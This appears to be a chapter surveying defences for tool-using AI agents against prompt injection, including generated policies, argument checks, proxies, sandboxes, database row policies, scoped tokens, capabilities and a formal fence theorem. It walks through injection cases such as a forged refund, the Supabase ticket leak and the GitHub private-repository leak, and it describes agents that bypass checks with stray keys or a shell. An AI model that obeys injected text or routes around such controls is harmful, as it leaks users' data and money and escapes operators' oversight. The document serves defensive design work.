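All of this works only if the attacker can't influence the lists. Suppose the shop let its agent maintain the list of approved refund accounts and add any that customers mentioned in their emails. An attacker could then send one email to get an account approved and a second to have a refund sent to it. Mellafe Zuvic concludes that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, and even if the model produced it long before the conversation began.

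The shop can accept that rule because its agent does the same few jobs all day. A personal assistant may get a different job every hour, so fixed rules suit it badly. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 file and email tasks. It completed 14.0 on average with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. Under a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, it completed 12.2 on average but could still forward emails when it shouldn't.

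Their own system, Conseca, has a model write a new policy for each request, which ordinary code then enforces. The model receives the request, the tool documentation and whatever context the developer has decided to trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed messages only from the user, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it prohibited deletion. The agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks under Conseca. When an email contained instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said.

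That was a single attack on a prototype, so it demonstrates the idea but doesn't establish a success rate. Developers also need to be careful about what they trust, because even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction, as Tsai and Bagdasarian note.

More basically, policies of this kind assume an honest user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may request wider permissions than anyone intended. This makes such policies unsuitable for the shop, whose agent takes requests from strangers. If a policy were generated from an attacker's email, the attacker would be setting the agent's permissions.

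### Policies that change during the task

Some honest requests don't contain enough information to write a policy from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At that point the agent needs permission only to find the email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

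Progent lets a model propose a new policy after each tool result but limits what the proposal can do. Write *A(P)* for the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that would break this condition. Restricting Slack posts to the user's own account passes. Adding the email tool is an expansion and needs approval, whether or not the injected text has fooled the model. This addresses a concern in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which warned that hostile tool results might loosen Progent's policy during an update.

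On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB (Agent Security Bench), the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these experiments, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee did not apply and the 1.0% measures how well the model wrote policies. With no updates to the first policy, the rate was 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed that policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

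A low attack success rate can also hide permissions that no attack happened to use. If the agent ignores an injected instruction, it never makes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have blocked it. Sharma and colleagues therefore present a defence with many calls that a task doesn't need and record which ones it would allow. Each call has a weight, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and the score is the allowed share of the total weight. They tested Progent and four other defences. Two of the five differed by less than 0.009 on this 0-to-1 scale, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks. A badly designed policy can evidently block useful work without improving security.

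*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that chooses permissions without using a model. Many online services already group their functions into scopes, the bundles of permissions that a user approves when connecting an app. Gmail's 79 functions, for example, fall into 10 scopes. MiniScope gives a scope more weight if it unlocks more functions. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. (*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one such set.) The user then approves any new scopes.

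If an email tells the agent to reply and then delete the email, the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. It added only 1–6% to running time. But Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use a permitted tool with different arguments, so once the user has allowed the agent to send email, it can send to anyone. MiniScope is a good way to draw up a tool list, but it would not have prevented the shop from losing $640.

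### Can anyone verify a generated policy?

Progent's solver compares each policy with the previous one, but nothing checks whether the first policy matches what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, treats checking that match as an open research problem. Under the paper's standard, a translation from plain-language instructions into formal rules is correct if both lead to the same decision in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because phrases such as "sensitive data" have no fixed meaning. Current systems mostly rely on one model call to do the translation, without checking the result.

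Formal tools can still catch some mistakes. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules, a solver looks for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator reviews the result before anyone uses it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a loop of drafting and criticism that turns the operator's prompts, policy documents and tool descriptions into Cedar, a language for access rules. A solver can detect that two refund rules contradict each other, but not that the shop forgot to mention the receiving account. Tool descriptions are also a risky source, since they may come from outside suppliers, including an attacker.

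For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses a model's prediction to set an upper limit on permissions before any text from the code repository or tool output is available. Helper agents can receive only permissions within that limit. The repository's contents can't raise the limit, though a poor prediction can still set it too high.

### A permitted tool with the attacker's argument

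*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) targets the shop's problem most directly. It describes "within-tool hijacking", in which the attacker keeps the tool the user wanted but changes a sensitive argument. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and a vetted set of tool definitions. For each expected call, it writes a permission with a limit on the number of uses and a rule for each argument. A sensitive argument must either match an exact value, usually one from the request, or come from a named source. The agent can fill in harmless arguments freely. Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions.

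Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but a message from another source tells it to pay $100 to a different account. The tool and amount are correct, but ToolFence blocks the payment because the recipient didn't come from the bill. If the agent needs a tool that the original permissions don't include, a separate model reviews the request and may grant it.

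The table gives the results for agents running on the model Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
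| AgentLAB | Several records, read over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using ASB and a different model. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, so these checks provide much of the security. Removing them barely changed the share of tasks completed under attack, but removing the option to grant new permissions lowered it from 44.3% to 35.8%.

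The zero attack success rate on AgentDojo comes from tests with six standard styles of attack, none designed to defeat ToolFence. Nasr and colleagues found that such low rates can rise sharply once attackers adapt to a defense. AgentLAB is a harder test because its attackers refined their text in advance and spread it over several records. ToolFence is weakest where it still relies on a model to decide what to allow. Some of the AgentLAB attacks succeeded by making a harmful step look like a necessary part of the job, which led the reviewing model to grant permissions that were too broad.

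An argument can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong. For example, a user asks the agent to email "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases of this type. A check on where the value came from allowed all 50. Their system, IntentFlow, compared the value with what the user had authorised and allowed none. It also completed all 50 harmless versions, using a hand-made directory that translates "my manager" into an address and needs upkeep. In a separate test of database and web addresses, IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests when it refused everything it couldn't resolve, and 28 when it could ask the user.

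IntentFlow blocked all but 24 (12%) of the 200 attacks that a tool list failed to stop. It blocked every attack on a recipient, file path or other argument that determines what a call can reach. The 24 successful attacks all changed content, such as an email's subject or the text of a file. These figures are probably optimistic, because Ameur and colleagues gave the system the correct user intentions and told it which documents contained injections.

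### When only the document contains the right value

A user tells an agent to pay an attached invoice. The account number appears only in the invoice, so a policy written beforehand can specify the number's source but not its value.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates information that completes a permission from information that expands it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the file's identifier completes the permission, while a request in the file to send a copy to an outsider would expand it. SARA, a system built on this distinction, kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% in its four main tests. But if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number on it completes the permission even if a criminal sent the invoice. ToolFence's rule about sources has the same limit, because the number did come from the invoice.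 Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tests. Under ToolFence's strictest settings, all five unauthorised calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's request itself gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

The account number on an invoice has to be checked against something the sender doesn't control. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a suitable mechanism. Each argument has a minimum level of trust, and a trusted procedure can certify a value that falls below it, but only for specified kinds of argument. For invoices, the procedure could be a lookup in the company's supplier records. The agent provides the supplier's name, and ordinary code fetches the account number on file. A forged invoice could then cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to an account the company has never used. A new supplier has no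 record, so someone has to confirm the account number another way, without relying on the phone number printed on the invoice.

The shop has the same problem when a customer's card has expired. It can send the customer a link to log in and enter new account details. The shop's software then adds the account to the permitted list for that order. A stranger who can't log in as the customer can't change the account by sending an email.

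## Enforcing the limit at the resource

A list of permitted refund accounts protects the shop only if every refund goes through the code that checks the list. Suppose the shop also gives its agent a shell, a tool that runs any command on the agent's computer, to open customers' attachments. Suppose too that the payment key is in a settings file on that computer. The stranger's email could then lead the agent to read the key and send the $640 refund request straight to the payment provider. Even with no bugs, ScopeGate could not block the request because it would never receive it.

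This setup breaks a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, under which "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A check on the refund tool covers only one path to the money. Any other tool, credential or program that reaches the same account needs the same check. Attackers look for unchecked paths, and a confused agent occasionally finds one by accident, as the PocketOS agent did when it came across a stray token.

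### Five places to check one refund

The shop wants refunds to go only to the card used for the purchase and to be no more than $150. It could put that rule in any of five places.

| Where the rule is | What a redirected agent can do about it |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Disregard it. The rule is just more text, competing with the attacker's text. |
| The agent framework, in code around the refund tool | Use the shell to call the payment provider directly. If the agent can write to the framework's files, it can also change the rule. |
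| A proxy, a separate program that holds the payment key and forwards requests to the provider | Look for another key, or for another tool with access to the same account. It can't edit the proxy or read the proxy's key. |
| The operating-system sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach | Send a bad refund by a permitted route. The sandbox can block the settings file and the provider's address, but it doesn't read amounts or account numbers. |
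| The payment account | Nothing, unless the agent's key also lets it change the account's settings. The provider applies the rule however the request arrives. |

The sandbox is useful mainly because it stops the agent from bypassing the proxy. The operating system applies the same limits to every program the agent starts, so a script the agent writes has no more access than the agent itself. If the sandbox allows connections only to the proxy's address, the agent can't use a stray payment key because it can't connect to the provider. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, or the agent could get the proxy's key.

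The exception in the last row matters because Mellafe Zuvic's scripted attack changed a merchant's payout account, which is a setting. A key that issues refunds should therefore not have permission to change the payout account.

Industry guidance now favours the lower rows of the table. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends limiting tools and actions from outside the agent's "reasoning loop", where manipulated text can't override the limits. *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises giving each agent its own identity and giving each session credentials limited to its job.

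Even a careful company can fail to apply a limit to every tool. Supabase, which hosts databases, publishes a server with a read-only mode that connects agents to those databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants* reproduces earlier instructions saying that read-only mode applied only to the two tools that work on the database itself. An agent in that mode could still create a project or a branch (a separate copy of the database for development). Supabase has since extended the mode to every tool that changes anything.

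### An instruction compared with a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured the difference between the first and third rows. The experiment used 200 tasks designed to make a model pick a tool outside its role. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer ordered an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each model received a list of between 71 and 182 tools. The paper tested each model first with no rule, then with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and finally behind a proxy that removed forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

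| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model choosing from a list can't pick a tool that isn't on it. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives. This second check matters more against prompt injection, because an attacker can give the model the name of a tool that isn't on the list.

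Models would probably break the rule less often in ordinary use than the middle column suggests, because the experiment required them to choose a tool and didn't let them refuse. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call 99% of the time, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. All three models are small, and stronger ones may do better. Still, the experiment shows that the same sentence can protect one model well and another hardly at all, so an operator who changes models can't assume that the protection carries over.

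The proxy refused no permitted calls, and its own processing took about 1.5 milliseconds in a typical request. Shortening the tool list still affected how often the models completed permitted tasks. Llama's success rate rose from 73.6% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%.

Uppala's proxy checks only which tool the agent uses, so a proxy for the shop would also need ScopeGate's argument rules.

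### Rules inside the database

The stranger's attack began with a search that returned another customer's order. A database can prevent that by itself. Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes two checks that the PostgreSQL database system runs before allowing access to a table. Grants determine whether a login may perform an operation on the table, such as reading or deleting, and policies determine which rows the operation applies to.

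The shop could let its agent's login read the orders table but not change it, and add a policy that limits the login to orders belonging to the customer whose email the agent is answering. If the agent then requested every order in the database, it would receive only that customer's. The policy would also apply to requests from the shell, as long as they used the same login.

The database needs a way to identify the customer whose orders the agent may see. A common method is to store the customer's number as a setting on the database connection. But if the agent can write its own database commands, it can change the setting and see another customer's orders. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent a fixed lookup in which the shop's software fills in the customer number, or by using a separate database login for each customer.

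According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass the policies, and a table's owner normally does too. Read-only logins can still expose data. PostgreSQL includes a predefined role that can read every table. A read-only login with this role can't delete the customer list, but it can copy it, which may be the worse loss for the shop.

### The Supabase demonstration

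In 2025 a team at General Analysis showed how an attacker can exploit an agent whose login skips the policies. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the team's hypothetical scenario. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which a customer has written as an attack. The assistant follows the instructions in that ticket, fetches private data from elsewhere in the database, and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

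The overly broad credential was a login called service_role, which bypasses all row policies. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that the policies "remain fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. Both accounts are accurate, because the database enforced its policies on all logins except exempt ones, and the agent was using an exempt login. Supabase also points out that no customer had reported a leak of this kind.

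A login that could read only the tickets table would have stopped the attack at the first step, because the assistant could not have read the private data. A read-only login would have stopped it later, when the assistant tried to write the data into the ticket. Limiting the login to the tickets table is safer, because an assistant that can read private data may have other ways to send it out, such as email or a web request.

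Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow embedded commands, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These lowered the risk but didn't remove it. The company's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. It concedes that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database, so for them a login with narrow permissions is more realistic protection.

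According to Supabase's setup guide, developers who register an app by hand should grant it write access to every available scope, because the server doesn't yet support finer-grained scopes. They can still select read-only mode, but that option is part of the web address the agent's software connects to. An agent that got hold of the app's access token could probably connect without the option.

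### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The user had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the attacker filed one containing instructions. When the user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the attacker's issue, collected material from the private repositories and published it in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request revealed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

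heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because GitHub's server worked with the permissions of the user's account. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* recommended GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which work only on chosen repositories. If the agent had held a token for the public repository alone, GitHub would have refused its requests for the private files, even if the agent had followed every instruction in the issue.

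Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing its own server. GitHub can't prevent the injection that way, but it could have blocked this particular leak if the user had chosen a narrower token. Invariant's better argument is that token permissions are rigid. Someone who works on both repositories needs access to both, and a token that covers both allows the leak again.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that an agent may work in only one repository per session. Software close to the agent has to enforce it, because the agent's access token doesn't record which repository the session started with. The published rule covers only a list of repository actions, so if a developer left a search tool off that list, an attacker could use that tool to read the other repositories.

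In August 2025, GitHub announced scanning for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This blocks a common way to steal credentials. It would not have caught the salary, which doesn't look like a password or key.

### Tokens for one service

A token is more dangerous if several services accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to state which server a token is for (the token's "audience") and servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. Under this rule, the shop's payment server must reject a token issued for its mail server.

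The rule also forbids a server from passing the agent's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if that service accepts the token, the agent can contact it directly and skip the server's rate limits, checks and monitoring. The service's logs may also attribute requests made with a forwarded token to the wrong caller.

Two features of the standard weaken this protection. Authorization is optional, so some servers don't use tokens at all. And when a call needs a permission the token lacks, the agent's software normally requests a new token with

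new permissions = old permissions ∪ permissions the call needs.

Letting an agent keep its earlier permissions when it gets new ones avoids asking the user for the same consent twice, but the permissions accumulate. An agent that needed write access for a task in the morning still has it when it reads a stranger's text in the afternoon. A separate token for the one operation that needs write access would be safer.

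Short token lifetimes help against theft because the thief has little time to use a stolen token. They help much less against a redirected agent, which already holds the token and can act at once (the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds).

### Narrowing a right before passing it on

An agent often passes part of its work to another program, which should get only some of the agent's rights. Hacking Distributed (2014), a blog on computer systems, explains macaroons, a kind of token designed for this. The holder of a macaroon can add conditions, called caveats, before passing it on, and the recipient can't remove them.

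This works through a chain of codes. Let *K* be a secret key known only to the service that issues the macaroon, and let HMAC be a standard function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The service computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "issue refunds")

and gives the shop's software the words together with *s*₀. The software adds the caveat "only order 1182" by computing

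*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only order 1182").

It gives the agent the words, the caveat and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The agent could add another caveat in the same way, such as "at most $18". It couldn't remove the first caveat without *s*₀, which it can't recover from *s*₁. When the macaroon comes back with a refund request, the service repeats the calculation from *K*, compares the result with the code it received, and checks that the request meets every caveat. A caveat can also set an expiry time. If there are several expiry times, the earliest applies, as Madden (2024) explains.

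The shop's software has to add the caveats before the agent receives the macaroon, because a redirected agent that holds the broad version can't be relied on to narrow it. Caveats also don't prevent theft, because anyone with a copy of a macaroon can use it. Adoption is the bigger obstacle, since the shop can use macaroons only if its payment provider does, and Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

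OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts, has a more conventional method called token exchange. A program sends its current token to an authorization server and requests a new one with fewer permissions for a named service. The program passes on the new token and keeps the old one. Unlike narrowing a macaroon, which the holder can do without contacting a server, each exchange goes through the authorization server, so the operator can log or refuse any exchange in one place. The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token has fewer permissions, so the operator has to configure the server to refuse requests for broader ones.

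### Who is making the request?

The hourly cap on deletions that Malhotra describes would fail if an agent could get a new allowance by renaming itself. With a cap of 20 an hour, an agent using 50 invented names could make 1,000 deletions an hour.

At Anthropic, a proxy runs beside each agent session, holds the real credentials, and attaches the session's identity to every outgoing call. When the agent starts a computing job, the cluster labels the job with that identity. Any jobs which that job starts inherit the label, so the agent can't get a new allowance by dividing the work among helpers.

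A server also needs to keep each user's data separate. If it keeps a shopping basket for each user, Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends storing the basket under the user ID in the verified token, not one the caller supplies. Otherwise, anyone who obtains or guesses a basket's number could use that basket.

The agent's identity, even when correct, doesn't show who is influencing it. After an injection, the proxy still attaches the support agent's true name to requests, and that name is the same whichever customer wrote the email. The shop's proxy should therefore also record the verified sender of the email that started the task.

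### A capability for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace standing permission with a short-lived capability for each call. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill. The agent proposes a payment and declares a purpose from a short list. A policy engine, which uses no language model, then checks that:

- the agent is not suspended, and the payment tool is in the catalogue;
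- the recipient has support in trusted text, such as the user's request;
- the policy permits the declared purpose;
- the agent's trust score is at least 0.8;
- the agent already holds a valid capability to read the balance, which the policy requires first;
- the new capability would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

If all of this is true, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action and resource. In the example policy the token lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. A separate gateway forwards the call only after checking that the signature is valid, the token has not expired or been revoked, and there is enough budget left.

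An agent can delegate a capability to a helper in the same session if the policy allows it. The helper's token covers the same action and resource, with no larger budget and no later expiry. The number of further delegations allowed must shrink at each step, so the chain can't continue forever. The gateway checks the whole chain on every call, so revoking any token disables every token below it.

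The trust score controls automatic revocation. It starts at 0.8, and each refused or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7, giving 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses its write permissions after the second such call and the rest after the third. A normal call raises the score *t* only slightly, to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*).

An attacker could use this score to block legitimate payments. After one refused call the score is 0.56, below the 0.8 needed to send money, and by the formula the agent would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. One injected email could therefore stop payments for a long time, even if it achieves nothing else. That is usually better than losing the money, but the operator needs a way to restore the agent's ability to pay that the agent itself cannot use.

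The table gives the share of attacks that actually carried out the harmful action.

| Benchmark | Model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

Without attacks, the agents' task completion rates were 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap. The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o either aimed only to change what the agent wrote to the user, or used an argument or data field that the policy did not cover. None of the attackers adapted to AgentCap, so the attack success rates of zero may not hold against attackers who do.

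With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap matched Progent's attack success rate, and the agent completed 78% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap compared with 68% under Progent. The test setup favoured AgentCap, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies in advance from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, whereas a model wrote Progent's during the run.

In a smaller test, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with tokens limited only by lifetime and number of calls. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls. The simpler tokens allowed eight calls before the budget ran out, because they didn't restrict what the agent did with each call.

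AgentCap still needs a sandbox, because its guarantee assumes that the agent can reach the tools only through the gateway. If the agent finds the bank's ordinary key in a file and can connect to the bank directly, it can use the bank without a capability.

### What the payment account cannot know

Unlike any check nearer the agent, the payment account holds the current state. Suppose one copy of the support agent stalls halfway through a refund and the shop gives the job to another copy. The stalled copy later resumes, with no record that the job was reassigned, and tries to pay again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a remedy in which each assignment carries a number and the resource rejects changes with an out-of-date number. The check has to be at the resource because the stalled copy is acting correctly on the information it has.

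But the account has no record of why anyone wants a refund. Suppose it returns money only to the card that paid, up to $150 at a time. A malicious email could still make the agent guess order numbers and refund 30 other customers who are happy with their purchases. The account would allow these refunds because each order exists, each card matches and each amount is within the limit. The shop would lose the money even though the attacker gains nothing. The shop's own software can prevent this because it has a record of whose email started the task and can refuse refunds on anyone else's orders.

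The purpose sent with a request has to come from something the attacker can't write, such as the shop's record of the verified sender or a payment limit that the user signed beforehand. A purpose written by the model doesn't help, because a redirected agent can falsely claim to be paying a bill. AgentCap's agents declare a purpose for every call, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the declaration as untrusted for this reason.

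## Withdrawing authority after untrusted content is read

Most of the checks described so far treat a tool call the same way regardless of what the agent has read. A fence is a rule that withdraws certain tools once the agent reads untrusted content. This lets the agent have broad permissions while it works with trusted text and narrow ones afterwards. It is difficult to choose which tools to withdraw, and when, while still letting the agent finish its task.

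### Tools that are dangerous only together

The shop's tools become dangerous when one agent can read customers' emails, look up orders and send email. If the agent could only read customers' emails, an attacker who redirected it would have nothing to steal. If it could look up orders and send email but read only messages from staff, no stranger could tell it where to send the data.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave a name to the combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can read private information, take in text that strangers may have written, and send something to the outside world. Removing any one of the three guards against this theft, and an operator can do it without measuring how often a model obeys injected instructions. Outbound communication is usually the easiest to remove, according to Willison's later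 notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which the company began offering to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound network requests.

A single email tool can supply all three parts of the combination, because it reads strangers' messages, gives access to private ones and sends new ones. The parts can also come from three separate tools, each of which may be safe until a user connects them all to the same agent, and none of their suppliers can prevent that. The number of tools an agent has therefore doesn't show whether it has the combination.

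The trifecta covers only stolen data, though, and the stranger's $640 refund didn't depend on any data leaving the shop. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

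An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer could limit it to email from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or have a person check each draft before it goes to a stranger.

Meta originally labelled every pair of properties "safe" in its diagram. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could change things only somewhere like an isolated sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on which systems the operator considers sensitive. The shop's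 payment account is clearly sensitive, so the support agent has all three properties and shouldn't work alone.

People who bought an agent to save work are likely to object to that verdict. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that useful agents usually need to read private data, understand outside material and take action, and that companies' pilot projects have failed because the agents were too restricted. Meta also concedes that the rule is awkward for background jobs, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

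Anthropic has offered evidence that the combination may no longer be so dangerous. In August 2026 it made Auto Mode the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in that mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that Auto Mode could catch a software package whose setup instructions direct the agent to install a second, malicious package. The result is impressive, but it applies to one product with a particular set of defences, so operators using other agents can't rely on it.

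### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Neither rule specifies exactly when the agent must lose a tool or which disclosures count as leaks. PlanTERS, the framework behind Dongol's machine-checked proofs, specifies both for agents that follow a fixed plan. A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. The model then carries out steps such as summarising an email, while a monitor outside the model allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

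A leak is hard to define when an agent is allowed to share some private data. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails an instruction to send the calendar, without asking for a meeting, and the model obeys. A classical standard called noninterference requires that nothing an outsider sees should depend on private data. Alice's agent fails that standard even when nobody attacks it, because it sends her calendar by design. Calling an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction is also too strict here, since the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting.

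PlanTERS compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan, monitor and starting memory, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent wouldn't leak the same information. Sending the calendar therefore doesn't count. But suppose Alice's agent also has a password reset code in its memory, and an injection makes it add the code to the reply. That leak counts, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

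More exactly, an agent leaks a pair of secrets (*s*₁, *s*₂) if an attacker who sends it the same messages in both cases sees something different when the secret is *s*₁ than when it is *s*₂. The real agent is "relatively secure" if

every pair it leaks is a pair that the reference agent also leaks.

The attacker may send the reference agent different messages from the ones that worked on the real agent. Disclosing Alice's calendar therefore passes the test, because the reference agent would disclose it in response to a genuine meeting request.

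This freedom also creates a loophole. Suppose an agent's plan is to read one guess at a PIN and reply "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes it send the whole PIN. An attacker could also tell any two PINs apart from the reference agent's reply, if the guess happened to be one of them. The agent that sends the whole PIN therefore satisfies the definition, even though a single guess normally reveals almost nothing. It doesn't satisfy Dongol's stricter version, in which the messages to the reference agent can't depend on the secrets.

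### The fence theorem

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent plans to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this plan doesn't include that. An instruction in the email can make the agent request a page from the attacker's website, with the account number in the address. The agent is secure with either the inbox tool or the web tool alone, but can leak the number if it has both, as Willison's rule predicts. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, the monitor will deny the request, and Alice will still get her summary.

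Dongol's fence theorem generalises this example:

When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could make the agent call. The agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan.

The reasoning is short. The real agent differs from the reference agent only in its injected calls. The monitor denies each of these without any effect that the attacker can see, so the attacker sees what they would have seen if the model had ignored the injection. The theorem also satisfies the stricter version of the definition. Its wording covers any text an attacker might write, but it depends on several assumptions:

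- Each injection causes a single tool call. It doesn't run a whole program that could overwrite the plan's stored data.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their timing. The proof compares only runs in which the same number of messages go out between one untrusted read and the next.
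- Trusted code runs the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't see refusals or the agent's internal steps.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders breaks this assumption.

Security engineers can check the last three conditions for a particular system, using the methods for enforcing limits at the resource. It is harder to know whether a real model meets the condition about when it obeys. A model might well try something else after a refusal. Dongol leaves such models to future work.

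The fence can also block useful work, which the theorem doesn't measure. If the monitor withdraws the email tool, the agent can't reply to the email it has just read. The reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either, so comparing the two agents doesn't reveal the loss. A monitor that refused every call would be perfectly secure by this definition, so operators have to measure completed tasks separately.

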